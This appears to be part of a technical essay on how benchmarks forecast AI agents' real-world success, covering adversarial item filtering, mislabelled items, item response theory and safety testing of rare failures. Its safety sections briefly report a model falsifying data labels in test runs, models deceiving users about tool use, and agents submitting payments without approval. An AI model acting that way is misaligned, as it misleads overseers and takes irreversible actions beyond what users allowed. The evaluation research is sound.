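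With a stronger agent, the effect was much smaller. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports OSWorld success rates with three different models for locating targets, ranging from 56.9% with the weakest to 60.1% with the strongest. If every attempt at every task had a 60.1% chance of success, the agent would succeed at least once in five attempts on 99% of the tasks, but it did so on only 72.0%. It therefore failed some tasks almost every time, which occasional missed clicks can't explain. This may be why a better model for locating targets made little difference.

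*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best agents had improved to more than 85% on a corrected version of OSWorld, above the human score of about 72% on the original. On OSWorld 2.0, where tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours and agents make about 318 tool calls, the best agent completed 20.6%. Under the independence formula, that completion rate would require 99.5% success on each call. The 99.5% isn't an estimate of click accuracy, because the documented failures include forgotten constraints, overlooked information and missing checks.

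A weighted click score can therefore help predict clicks and show whether clicking is the reason an agent fails. Items used to forecast task completion should be whole tasks, stratified by features such as their length, the programs they use and whether the agent can undo its mistakes.

### Which kinds of work the benchmarks cover

Strata can also be missing at the level of whole tasks, because most benchmarks cover only a few kinds of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labor market. The study used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to occupations and skills in O\*NET, a government database of what workers do. In a check on 90 tasks, two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

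Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics occupations, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Some other fields received little attention even though much of their work is done on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

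The tasks also covered skills unevenly. Many involved getting information or working with computers, while few involved dealing with other people. The paper states that the two common skills together represent less than 5% of employment. Its own figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

Employment shares can't serve directly as weights for a deployment forecast. A field may employ many people who never use an agent, and programmers may account for a much larger share of agents' work than of employment. For a company, the right weights come from its own mix of tasks. Comparing benchmarks with employment shares is more useful for finding empty strata. The 43 benchmarks together covered only 56.5% of the work categories in the researchers' classification.

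### Tasks built from companies' requirements

Lu and colleagues built AlphaEval to fill some of these gaps. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies and cover six fields, including finance, purchasing and health care. The researchers spent about a month with each company, watching how people did the work, agreeing on a part that could stand alone as a test, and obtaining or checking reference answers. One company said it needed Word documents converted to a data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the work also involved finding the phases of a clinical trial, the rules that trigger each visit and the constraints between them.

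The tests keep this kind of unstated requirement. In one, the agent reads 24 résumés and picks six candidates. Its score depends on how well its choices match the company's actual interview list. The best of 14 combinations of model and product, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.4 overall, with 83.4 in purchasing but 35.9 in hiring.

The overall score gives each field equal weight. If each task counted equally, the best combination would score 66.8. For a company that needs help only with purchasing, the relevant score is the one for purchasing, where the same model scored higher in GitHub Copilot and Cursor, at 88.1. Lu and colleagues also weighted the fields by the cost of having people do the work. Under those weights, Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in Codex, even though its average score was lower. A score weighted by labor cost estimates the value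 of an agent's work, whereas a score weighted by frequency estimates how often the agent succeeds.

AlphaEval's tasks are more realistic than most, but they aren't a random sample of the companies' work. The researchers and companies chose tasks that they could separate from the rest of a workflow, and several fields have only 11 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 graded many of the answers, including its own. In a check of 1,000 judgments, it agreed with a lenient human expert 89.7% of the time and with a stricter one 85.0% of the time. The study doesn't track whether customers accept more work from higher-scoring agents after deployment. A company could check this by recording a forecast for each field and comparing it with the share of deliverables its customers accept.

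### How a better agent changes its own workload

Even a perfect log of how people use the current agent can give the wrong weights for a new one. People tend to give an agent the tasks it does well and do the others themselves, so its log contains few hard tasks. A better agent will receive more hard tasks.

Suppose an office has 600 easy and 400 hard tasks a month. Its current agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so people give it 540 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones. A new agent succeeds on 97% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. Once people have some experience with it, they give it 280 of the hard tasks.

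| | Current agent | New agent, forecast from the old log | New agent, after people adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks as a share of its work | 13% | 13% | 34% |
| Success rate | 89.2% | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| Tasks completed per month | 553 | 588 | 748 |

The forecast is 3.6 points too high, although both the old log and the benchmark accuracies are correct. The success rate also understates the improvement, since it rises by only 2 points while the new agent completes 35% more tasks. With a larger shift toward hard tasks, the success rate could fall even though the new agent is better at every difficulty level.

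To avoid this error, the evaluator needs a record of all the work people could have given the agent, including the tasks they did themselves. The new agent would succeed on 90.2% of the office's full 1,000 tasks. A forecast that gives both this figure and the 94.8% for the present workload is more useful than either figure alone. The evaluator can also test the new agent on a random sample of the tasks people normally do themselves, have someone check the results, and update the weights as the workload changes.

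Standards can change along with the workload. While Lu and colleagues were developing AlphaEval, several of the companies raised their requirements as agents improved. An agent's measured success can then fall even if the agent and its tasks stay the same. Grading one sample of outputs under both the old and new standards shows how much of the fall comes from stricter grading.

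## When items chosen because models fail them mislead about capability

Some benchmark items are hard because the task itself is hard. Clicking a checkbox 10 pixels wide, for example, is hard wherever it occurs. Other items are in a benchmark because a model failed them. A model's score on these adversarially selected items can differ greatly from its success rate in deployment, no matter how carefully an evaluator weights the strata.

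### Selecting by feature or by result

Suppose an agent hits 60% of 10-pixel checkboxes. It would score 60% on a benchmark made only of such checkboxes, and an evaluator could use that score in a weighted forecast. If the benchmark's makers had kept only the checkboxes the agent missed, its score would be 0%, and no choice of weights could correct the forecast.

Benchmark makers can collect items that a model fails by filtering an existing dataset and discarding the items the model gets right. They can also ask people or another AI system to write new items until the model fails. Some benchmarks, such as ComponentBench-Core, select items both by their features and by model results, while ScreenSpot-Pro's items are hard because of the software they come from.

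### How AFLite filters a dataset

The best-known filtering method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced and which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested on several datasets. Its purpose is to remove items that a model can answer from unintended clues. People who write thousands of test questions tend to leave such clues, for instance by using certain words more often when the answer is "no". AFLite finds these items without anyone having to know what the clues are:

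1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. WinoGrande's makers used 6,000 of 53,000 items.
2. Have this model convert each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents the item's content.
3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the numbers for one part and have it predict the answers to the other part.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
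5. Remove the items with the highest scores, as long as they reach a set threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a dataset in which a model must classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 92.6% on the original dataset. It scored 62.6% after the researchers used its representations to filter both the training and the test items. With a random training set of the same size, it scored 88.3%, so the smaller amount of training data explains only about 4 points of the 30-point drop.

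Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove some genuinely easy items along with those that contain clues.

### Two equally good models and one filter

AFLite filters items with weak classifiers, so the full model can still solve some of the items that remain. A stricter filter keeps only the items the full model fails, which makes the distortion easy to calculate.

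Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 items right, and the benchmark's makers keep only the 200 items that A fails. A then scores 0%, and B's score depends on how many of those items it also fails.

| Items that both models fail | A's score on the 200 items | B's score on the 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 50% |
| 40 | 0% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

If the two models' errors are independent, they share about 40 failures and B scores 80% on the filtered set. If B is a close relative of A and makes the same mistakes, it scores near zero. The filtered set therefore measures how much B's errors resemble A's, although the two models are equally good on the full set. A much weaker model that gets 60% of the full set right would also score about 60% on the filtered set if its errors were independent of A's. It would then rank far above A.

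### Mislabelled items collect among the failures

Filtering also concentrates faulty items. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items have the wrong reference answer, and A answers all 50 correctly, so they are marked wrong and count among its 200 failures. Faulty items make up 5% of the full set but 25% (50 of 200) of the filtered set. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95% on the full set and 75% on the filtered set.

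The share of faulty items in the filtered set grows as the filtering model improves. If a better model fails only 100 items, including the same 50 faulty ones, half of the set is faulty. If it fails only 60, including those 50, the share is 83%.

An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, found faulty tests concentrated among the problems that models often fail. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the company examined 27.6% of the problems, which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. At least 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 problems, is therefore faulty. An evaluator who built a "hard" version from the problems that models often fail would get a set in which most problems have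 faulty tests.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI later withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, because of flawed tasks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and found that 16 had wrong or physically impossible reference answers. Without a comparable set of easier questions, that count doesn't show whether selection for difficulty caused the errors.

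Faulty items can also hide differences between strong models. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes a corrected version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. This suggests that most of the errors originally counted against Claude came from faults in the benchmark.

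Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this pattern to find wrong labels. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to each item. The first curve assumes that a sufficiently able model always gives the reference answer, and the second assumes that it never does. If the second fits better, the item is suspect, because stronger models disagree with the reference more often than weaker ones. GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' assessments, judged 95% of the 200 most suspect items to be mislabelled.

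A much simpler rule ranked items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the reference answer, and 91.5% of its top 200 items had wrong labels. That rule is almost the same as an adversarial filter that uses the ten best models, so on these benchmarks, choosing the items that strong models fail mostly meant choosing items with wrong labels. The proportion of wrong labels would be lower on a benchmark with many questions beyond the models' ability.

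### What filtering did to rankings in 2021

The effect of filtering on a model's score would matter less if the ranking of models stayed the same. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, the model must identify how two sentences are related. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

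The researchers adapted AFLite to filter only the test items. They trained its classifiers on separate training data, using one model's representations, and removed the test items that the classifiers predicted well. They repeated this with each of the 18 models' representations, then ran all 18 models on every filtered set.

Stronger filtering models generally produced harder sets. On the full MNLI test, most models scored 80% to 90%. When the strongest model did the filtering, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the filtering model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Most models fell several places when the filter used their own underlying model, and none rose.

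Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining items may be so hard that most models are close to guessing, so a few lucky answers can change the order. A larger test would reduce noise from guessing, but it wouldn't remove a bias against the model that did the filtering.

Stronger filters also kept more items on which human annotators disagreed. Some of those items may be mislabelled, and others may be ambiguous, which would make a single "correct" answer a poor standard for them.

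Datasets that people wrote to defeat a model showed a similar pattern, though only a few existed. ANLI's writers saw a model's answers as they worked and tried to make it fail. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-large, a newly trained copy of that model scored well below chance, while most other models scored close to chance.

### Newer tests with panels of models

Recent benchmarks often use several models to filter items. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, dropped questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) examined how much such filtering penalizes the models in the panel.

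Suppose a panel has eight models and the evaluator keeps items that at most three of them solve. A model's result affects whether an item is kept only when exactly three of the other seven solve it. In that case, the item is kept if the model fails it and removed if the model passes. Li proves that, for any panel and threshold, a model's effect on which items are kept can't raise its score on those items if the evaluator scores the same answers used to select them.

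The penalty was smaller in larger panels. Using stored results, Li assembled random panels and compared each member's score with what it would have been if an outside model had replaced it on the panel. On BigCodeBench, the penalty was 4.07 points in a panel of 8 models and 0.39 in a panel of 96. On MMLU, it was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64.

About a third of the penalty remained when panels voted with answers to one style of prompt and Li scored their members on answers to another. The penalty also applied to models related to the panel's members. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, members of that family that hadn't voted scored 0.66 points lower than they would have with a more varied panel, relative to similar models from other families. This difference is small, but it could change the order of models that are nearly tied.

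Li's results for MMLU-Pro help to decide between the two readings from 2021. Among 5 of the filtering models and 70 unrelated systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order between the full set of questions and the questions kept for MMLU-Pro. Random subsets of the same size would change 16 to 39 pairs. But among the systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions (guessing gives 25%), 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than with random subsets. Most of the order changes among unrelated systems therefore involved systems scoring close to the guessing level.

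Li also found bias against models related to those used for filtering. Llama 2 models held four of the panel's eight votes. When Li added 79 systems derived from the filtering models, 36 pairs changed order by more than chance could explain, and in every pair the system that lost ground came from the Llama 2 family. MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after filtering, and Li couldn't separate the review's effect from the panel's. Both readings from 2021 could still be partly right.

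### Instructions written to make a model miss

*Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically searches for failures in agents that click. Given a screenshot and a target, GPT-4.1 writes several instructions that identify the target, and the grounding model under test attempts them. GPT-4.1 then examines the instructions the model got right, explains what made them easy, and plans harder ones, for instance by referring to neighboring controls or exploiting icons that look alike.

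The cycle repeats up to ten times, stopping early if the system finds five instructions that make the model miss. GPT-4.1 then checks the failing instructions against each other and the image, discards those that describe the target wrongly, and keeps the one least likely to fit another control.

The paper's reported success rate of up to 84% is the share of failing instructions that people judged to be correct descriptions of the target. The grounding model failed all of these instructions by construction, so the rate doesn't measure how often it fails. The other 16% or more were faulty, even after the automatic check. For one model, the check raised the share of failing instructions that were correct from 62.0% to 82.1%.

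The researchers ran the search on 50 screenshots for each of two models. For one of them, UGround-V1-7B, the published percentages are consistent with 32 correct instructions on which the model failed, so the search found at least one such instruction for about 64% of the screenshots. That is useful to a developer, but an operator also needs to know how often people write such instructions.

The same study gives failure rates on instructions that were not chosen because models failed them. One set describes the target directly, with added typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases. A broader set of 1,712 instructions describes 100 targets in many ways, including by their position relative to other controls.

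| Model | Fails direct instructions | Fails varied instructions | Fails instructions chosen against UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-7B | 1.3% | 22.6% | 100% |
| UGround-V1-2B | 3.1% | 39.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.5% | 20.6% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI Operator | 3.0% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

UGround-V1-7B's failure rate can be 1%, 23% or 100%, depending on how the researchers chose the instructions. The selected instructions were also hard for its smaller version and several other models, so some of their difficulty isn't specific to one model. Operator found them no harder than the varied instructions, but there were only 32 of them, so its failure rate on them has a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points either way.

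If 90% of the instructions in an office were direct and 10% were like the varied ones, UGround-V1-7B would miss about 3.4% of its targets (0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 22.6). This figure is only illustrative, because the researchers chose targets that GPT-4.1 considered easy to confuse with others and, among those, preferred large and clearly visible ones, so small targets are scarce. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to make the agent fail, which doesn't hold when attackers choose the inputs.

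### What hard items are good for

Hard items are still worth collecting. If two models hit 99.0% and 99.5% of ordinary targets, a benchmark of 1,000 such targets separates them by only five clicks. The gap is often wider on harder items, as it was for the specialist models that nearly tied on ScreenSpot-v2 but not on ScreenSpot-Pro. Failures also help developers decide what to fix. A list of instructions that UGround-V1-7B misread is more useful for improving it than another thousand Save buttons that it clicked correctly.

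Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives a precise account of which items are most useful for measuring a model. A common extension of the Rasch model that She and Lin used adds a second property of each item, discrimination, so that the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. The amount an answer reveals about ability, called its Fisher information, is

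I = a² × P × (1 − P).

An item provides the most information about a model's ability when P, the model's chance of passing it, is one half. If the item's discrimination, a, is 1, it then provides 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.0475 for an item the model passes 95% of the time and 0.0099 for one it passes 99% of the time. One even-chance item therefore provides about as much information as 5 of the 95% items or 25 of the 99% items.

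The formula also shows that items a model is certain to fail are no more informative than items it is certain to pass, since the information is 0 when P is 0. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about a collection of 5,255 items, many of which provided little information about a given model because they were much too hard or much too easy for it. Keeping every item that A fails is therefore a poor way to measure A, even if precision is the only goal.

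### Why informative items are not representative

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this theory to choose different items for each model. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then tests a new model adaptively by always picking the remaining item that is most informative at the model's estimated ability, so it soon gives harder items to stronger models.

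The researchers tested the method on versions of six models saved at different points in training. To check whether a score measured a general ability, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability. With 10 random items and ordinary accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with item response theory reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the average error was 8.3 places for the full method and 9.1 for ordinary accuracy.

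Fluid Benchmarking also avoided faulty items, which adversarial filters tend to select. A test of 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive test contained 0.01. A mislabelled item usually has low discrimination, because able models don't pass it more often than weak ones, so the formula assigns it little information.

The share of items a model passes in an adaptive test can't predict its success in use. Suppose 90% of an agent's real tasks have a difficulty of −1, the other 10% have a difficulty of 2, and the discrimination parameter a is 1 for all of them. An agent with an ability of 2 passes 95% of the easier tasks and 50% of the harder ones, so it succeeds on 91% overall. An agent with an ability of 3 succeeds on 96%. If each agent's adaptive test consists of items at its own level, both pass about half of them.

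For this reason, She and Lin didn't score their adaptive tests by raw pass rate. To forecast success in deployment, an evaluator can instead estimate an agent's ability from informative items, then average its predicted chance of success over a representative set of real tasks. The difficulties of those tasks have to be on the same scale as those of the test items, which requires results from several agents on at least a sample of the tasks.

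The scale also needs regular updates. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of the original models solved all get about the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't rank them. It would move a much stronger model straight to those items, with no basis for choosing among them.

### Do such tests understate ability?

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that absolute scores on adversarial tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", though researchers often cite results on these tests as evidence of what models can't do. If a model makes any errors, someone can build a test from them on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, whatever their ability. Even a careful person could score zero, because people disagree about the right answer to some language questions, and the test's makers could keep only those where this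 person differs from the majority.

Bowman found papers that cited ANLI results as if they described language models' general ability, without mentioning that the test's writers had tried to make a model fail. Other papers relied on failures of systems that were already out of date. In a well-known 2017 case, researchers added misleading sentences to a reading test, and the best system they studied scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions. By 2019, a newer model had scored 69 and 77, but papers continued to cite the original result as a limitation of current systems.

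In Bowman's view, understating what models can do causes practical problems. Operators who see a system working well will stop trusting researchers who say it can't work, and may then ignore their warnings about real harms such as bias. Governments and companies may also prepare too late for more capable systems.

Le Bras and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that ordinary benchmarks overstate ability. They trained a version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. It should have done little better than guessing, but it got 72.0% right on the original dataset. Many items therefore contained clues to the answer, and RoBERTa's 92.6% with both sentences is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. On the filtered dataset, the one-sentence version scored 48.5%.

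This evidence shows that the original score was inflated, but not that 62.6% is correct. The ten-point fall in human accuracy suggests that the filter also removed some valid, easy items. Bowman accepts that AFLite's weak classifiers avoid the problem of a guaranteed zero, but objects that the filter can still lower scores by an arbitrary amount unrelated to the skill being tested. It would be fairer to replace the items that a model can solve from one sentence, because that fault is defined independently of whether the full model fails.

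It also matters whether a clue exists in deployment. A clue that comes from the habits of paid question writers will be missing from real text. But when an agent finds a button by matching the instruction to the button's label, it is using a clue that real software provides. Removing such items because they are too predictable would make the benchmark less like the agent's job.

Bowman objects to absolute scores on adversarial tests, and the paper treats using such tests to compare models as a largely separate question. It proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Such a report on the instruction-writing system would note that UGround-V1-7B scores 31.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-4.1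 wrote the instructions to make UGround-V1-7B miss.

### Checking a filtered set for distortion

Evaluators should exclude from the ranking any model that helped choose the items, along with its close relatives, or report them separately. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, makes such models easy to identify by listing, for each of five model families, the versions that filtered its items and the versions it evaluated. Only Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both lists.

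People who don't know the models' answers should then check a sample of the labels. Starting with the items that the strongest models fail is efficient, but the sample should also include some that they pass. Otherwise the check will miss wrong labels that match a model's wrong answer. After removing the faulty items, the evaluator should recalculate every score, since the corrections may affect some models far more than others.

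A comparison of rankings on the filtered and unfiltered items needs a baseline, because any smaller set will reorder some models by chance. Li used random subsets of the same size. Between BigCodeBench and its Hard version, 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order, which is within the range of 615 to 975 for random subsets. The evaluator should also look separately at models that score close to the guessing level, because their order means little.

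Finally, makers should publish the selection rule, including which models' votes they counted, the threshold, how they treated ties, and how many candidate items they started with. Li audited ten benchmarks built by fixed rules, without model votes, and found that five had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. The number of candidates matters because a test set of 200 items that a model failed means a failure rate of 20% if there were 1,000 candidates, but 0.2% if there were 100,000.

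If the benchmark's makers also keep a random sample of the discarded items, an evaluator can correct for the selection. In the example with models A and B, the filter kept 200 items and discarded 800. If the makers save 100 of the discarded items, each one stands for eight. A fails all 200 kept items and passes all 100 saved ones, so its estimated success rate is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. If B passes half of the kept items, it must pass 700 of the 800 discarded ones to match A overall, so it should pass about 87.5% of the saved sample. Its estimate is then (100 + 700) / 1,000, which is also 80%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If the 1,000 candidates came from a random sample of real use, 80% is also a forecast of both models' success rate in deployment.

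## When hard cases should count for more in safety judgments

A score weighted to match deployment counts all failures equally, so a misclick that wastes five seconds lowers it as much as one that deletes a customer's records. It also gives rare situations almost no weight. People who judge an agent's safety have questions they can't answer with such a score, and they need different weights for each question.

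| Safety question | How to weight the cases | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm will ordinary use cause? | By frequency in use and by severity | Harm per day or per million actions |
| How likely is a rare, severe failure? | Test suspected danger spots more often, then correct for their real frequency | The chance of at least one such failure over a period of use |
| Can someone who chooses the inputs make the agent fail? | By what an attacker can achieve, regardless of natural frequency | The chance that an attack of a stated strength succeeds |

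### Harm in ordinary use

For ordinary use, an evaluator multiplies how often each kind of situation occurs by how often the agent fails in it and how much harm a failure does:

expected harm = number of actions × (q₁f₁s₁ + q₂f₂s₂ + … + qₖfₖsₖ).

As before, q is a stratum's share of use. The agent's failure rate in the stratum is f, and the severity s is the average harm from one failure.

Suppose an agent makes one million clicks a day, and 0.1% of them are next to a control whose effect can't be undone, such as a permanent Delete button. If 2% of those 1,000 clicks go wrong, the agent makes 20 harmful clicks a day. These errors lower its average accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, too little to show up in any published score.

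Accounting for the severity of failures can reverse the ranking of two agents. In the table, an ordinary miss costs 5 cents' worth of someone's time, and a harmful click costs $500.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary clicks | 2% | 3% |
| Failure rate beside irreversible controls | 2% | 0.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmful clicks per day | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of all failures per day | about $11,000 | about $4,000 |

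Agent D misses more often but does much less damage. The $500 assumed for each harmful click is a guess, as severity figures often are, but the evaluator can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. D's extra ordinary misses cost about $500 a day, and C makes 15 more harmful clicks a day, so D is the better choice if a harmful click costs more than about $33. For harms with no agreed price, such as injuries, reporting the expected number of failures at each level of severity is clearer than adding everything up.

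Clicks beside irreversible controls are rare, so the evaluator needs a separate set of them to measure the 2% failure rate. With 1,000 such items, the margin of error is 0.9 percentage points. Weighting the results by the real frequency of these clicks, 0.1%, gives a forecast of 11 to 29 harmful clicks a day.

Hard cases are a poor guide to ordinary harm unless a test includes them as often as they occur in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing a new model at OpenAI. In the first, they took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. In the second, they used OpenAI's usual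 set of challenging prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

After each release, the researchers checked which kinds of misbehavior had become more or less common. When a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts had done so 54% of the time, close to chance. The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would hold. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behavior that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked.

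### Actions that need permission

An agent should often stop and ask before taking an irreversible action. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) describes NeXUI, a benchmark for agents that help blind and visually impaired people use websites. In 43 of its 225 tasks, the agent has to stop before an important final action. In one task, it enters all the details for a payment but must not press the payment button without the user's approval. If it does, it commits a critical safety violation and fails the whole task.

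An agent that did everything else perfectly but never asked for approval would pass 182 of the 225 tasks, or 81%. In an office where 1% of tasks need approval, its frequency-weighted score would be 99%. Neither score shows that the agent spends money without permission every time it can, so the 43 tasks that need approval should have a separate score.

That result should cover only the runs in which the agent reached the final action. Suppose an agent reaches it in 20 of the 43 tasks and goes ahead without approval in 4. Its violation rate is 20%, but dividing by all 43 tasks would give 9% and make the agent look safer because it often fails before that point. This matters for current results on NeXUI because the best of the three Gemini models Patapati tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed only 44% of 25 validation tasks. The models worked from text descriptions of the pages instead of screenshots.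 The published results don't separate the tasks that require a stop.

OpenAI separated one severe category, financial transactions, when it tested a 2025 version of Operator, its browser agent. OpenAI reported that Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of the financial transactions.

Separate results also let people keep an agent away from the tasks it handles badly. Gans models this by setting the gain from using AI on a task at 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error and q is smaller when errors do more harm or are harder to check. (This q is not the share of use.) In his example, a bridge has 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and the average σ² on a span is its length divided by 6. With q = 1, using AI gains 0.67 on the short spans and loses 0.33 on the long ones. Someone who can't tell the spans apart and uses AI on all of them loses 0.13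 on average, because long spans make up 80% of the distance. Being able to tell them apart lets that person use AI only on the short spans and gain 0.13. An office makes the same kind of choice when it lets an agent fill in payment forms but has a person submit them.

### What zero failures can rule out

An agent that passes every test may still have a considerable failure rate. If it fails each test independently with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p, about 3 / n, is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 tests the limit is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.

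| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Harmful clicks per day at that limit, from 1,000 risky ones |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% | 67 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

An agent that passed all of NeXUI's stopping tasks could therefore fail to stop for approval in about one of every 15 similar cases. This limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. Three hundred versions of the same dialog box provide much less evidence than 300 different dialog boxes.

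A small test can easily miss a rare behavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model at the time, when the research organization Apollo Research tested Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find no falsified labels 60% of the time.

If a failure matters even at a rate of one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. This works only if the evaluator has some idea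 which situations are dangerous and the conversations recorded with the earlier model include them. Those conversations may not include them if the new model can use tools that the earlier one lacked.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another approach recognizes that a query can be dangerous even if the model answers it safely on the first attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the behavior in question. They measure it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer. Each test query then gets a probability instead of a pass or fail, and the highest probabilities show how close the model is to failing.

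Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log p(n) = c × n^(−d),

where c and d are constants. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The researchers fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

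Suppose the value is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst query among 100 and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst among 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. The formula forecasts a value of about 1 in 460 for the worst query among 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst among 100,000. A test that tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have found no failure.

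Low probabilities can also add up without any single dangerous query. If a deployment has n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

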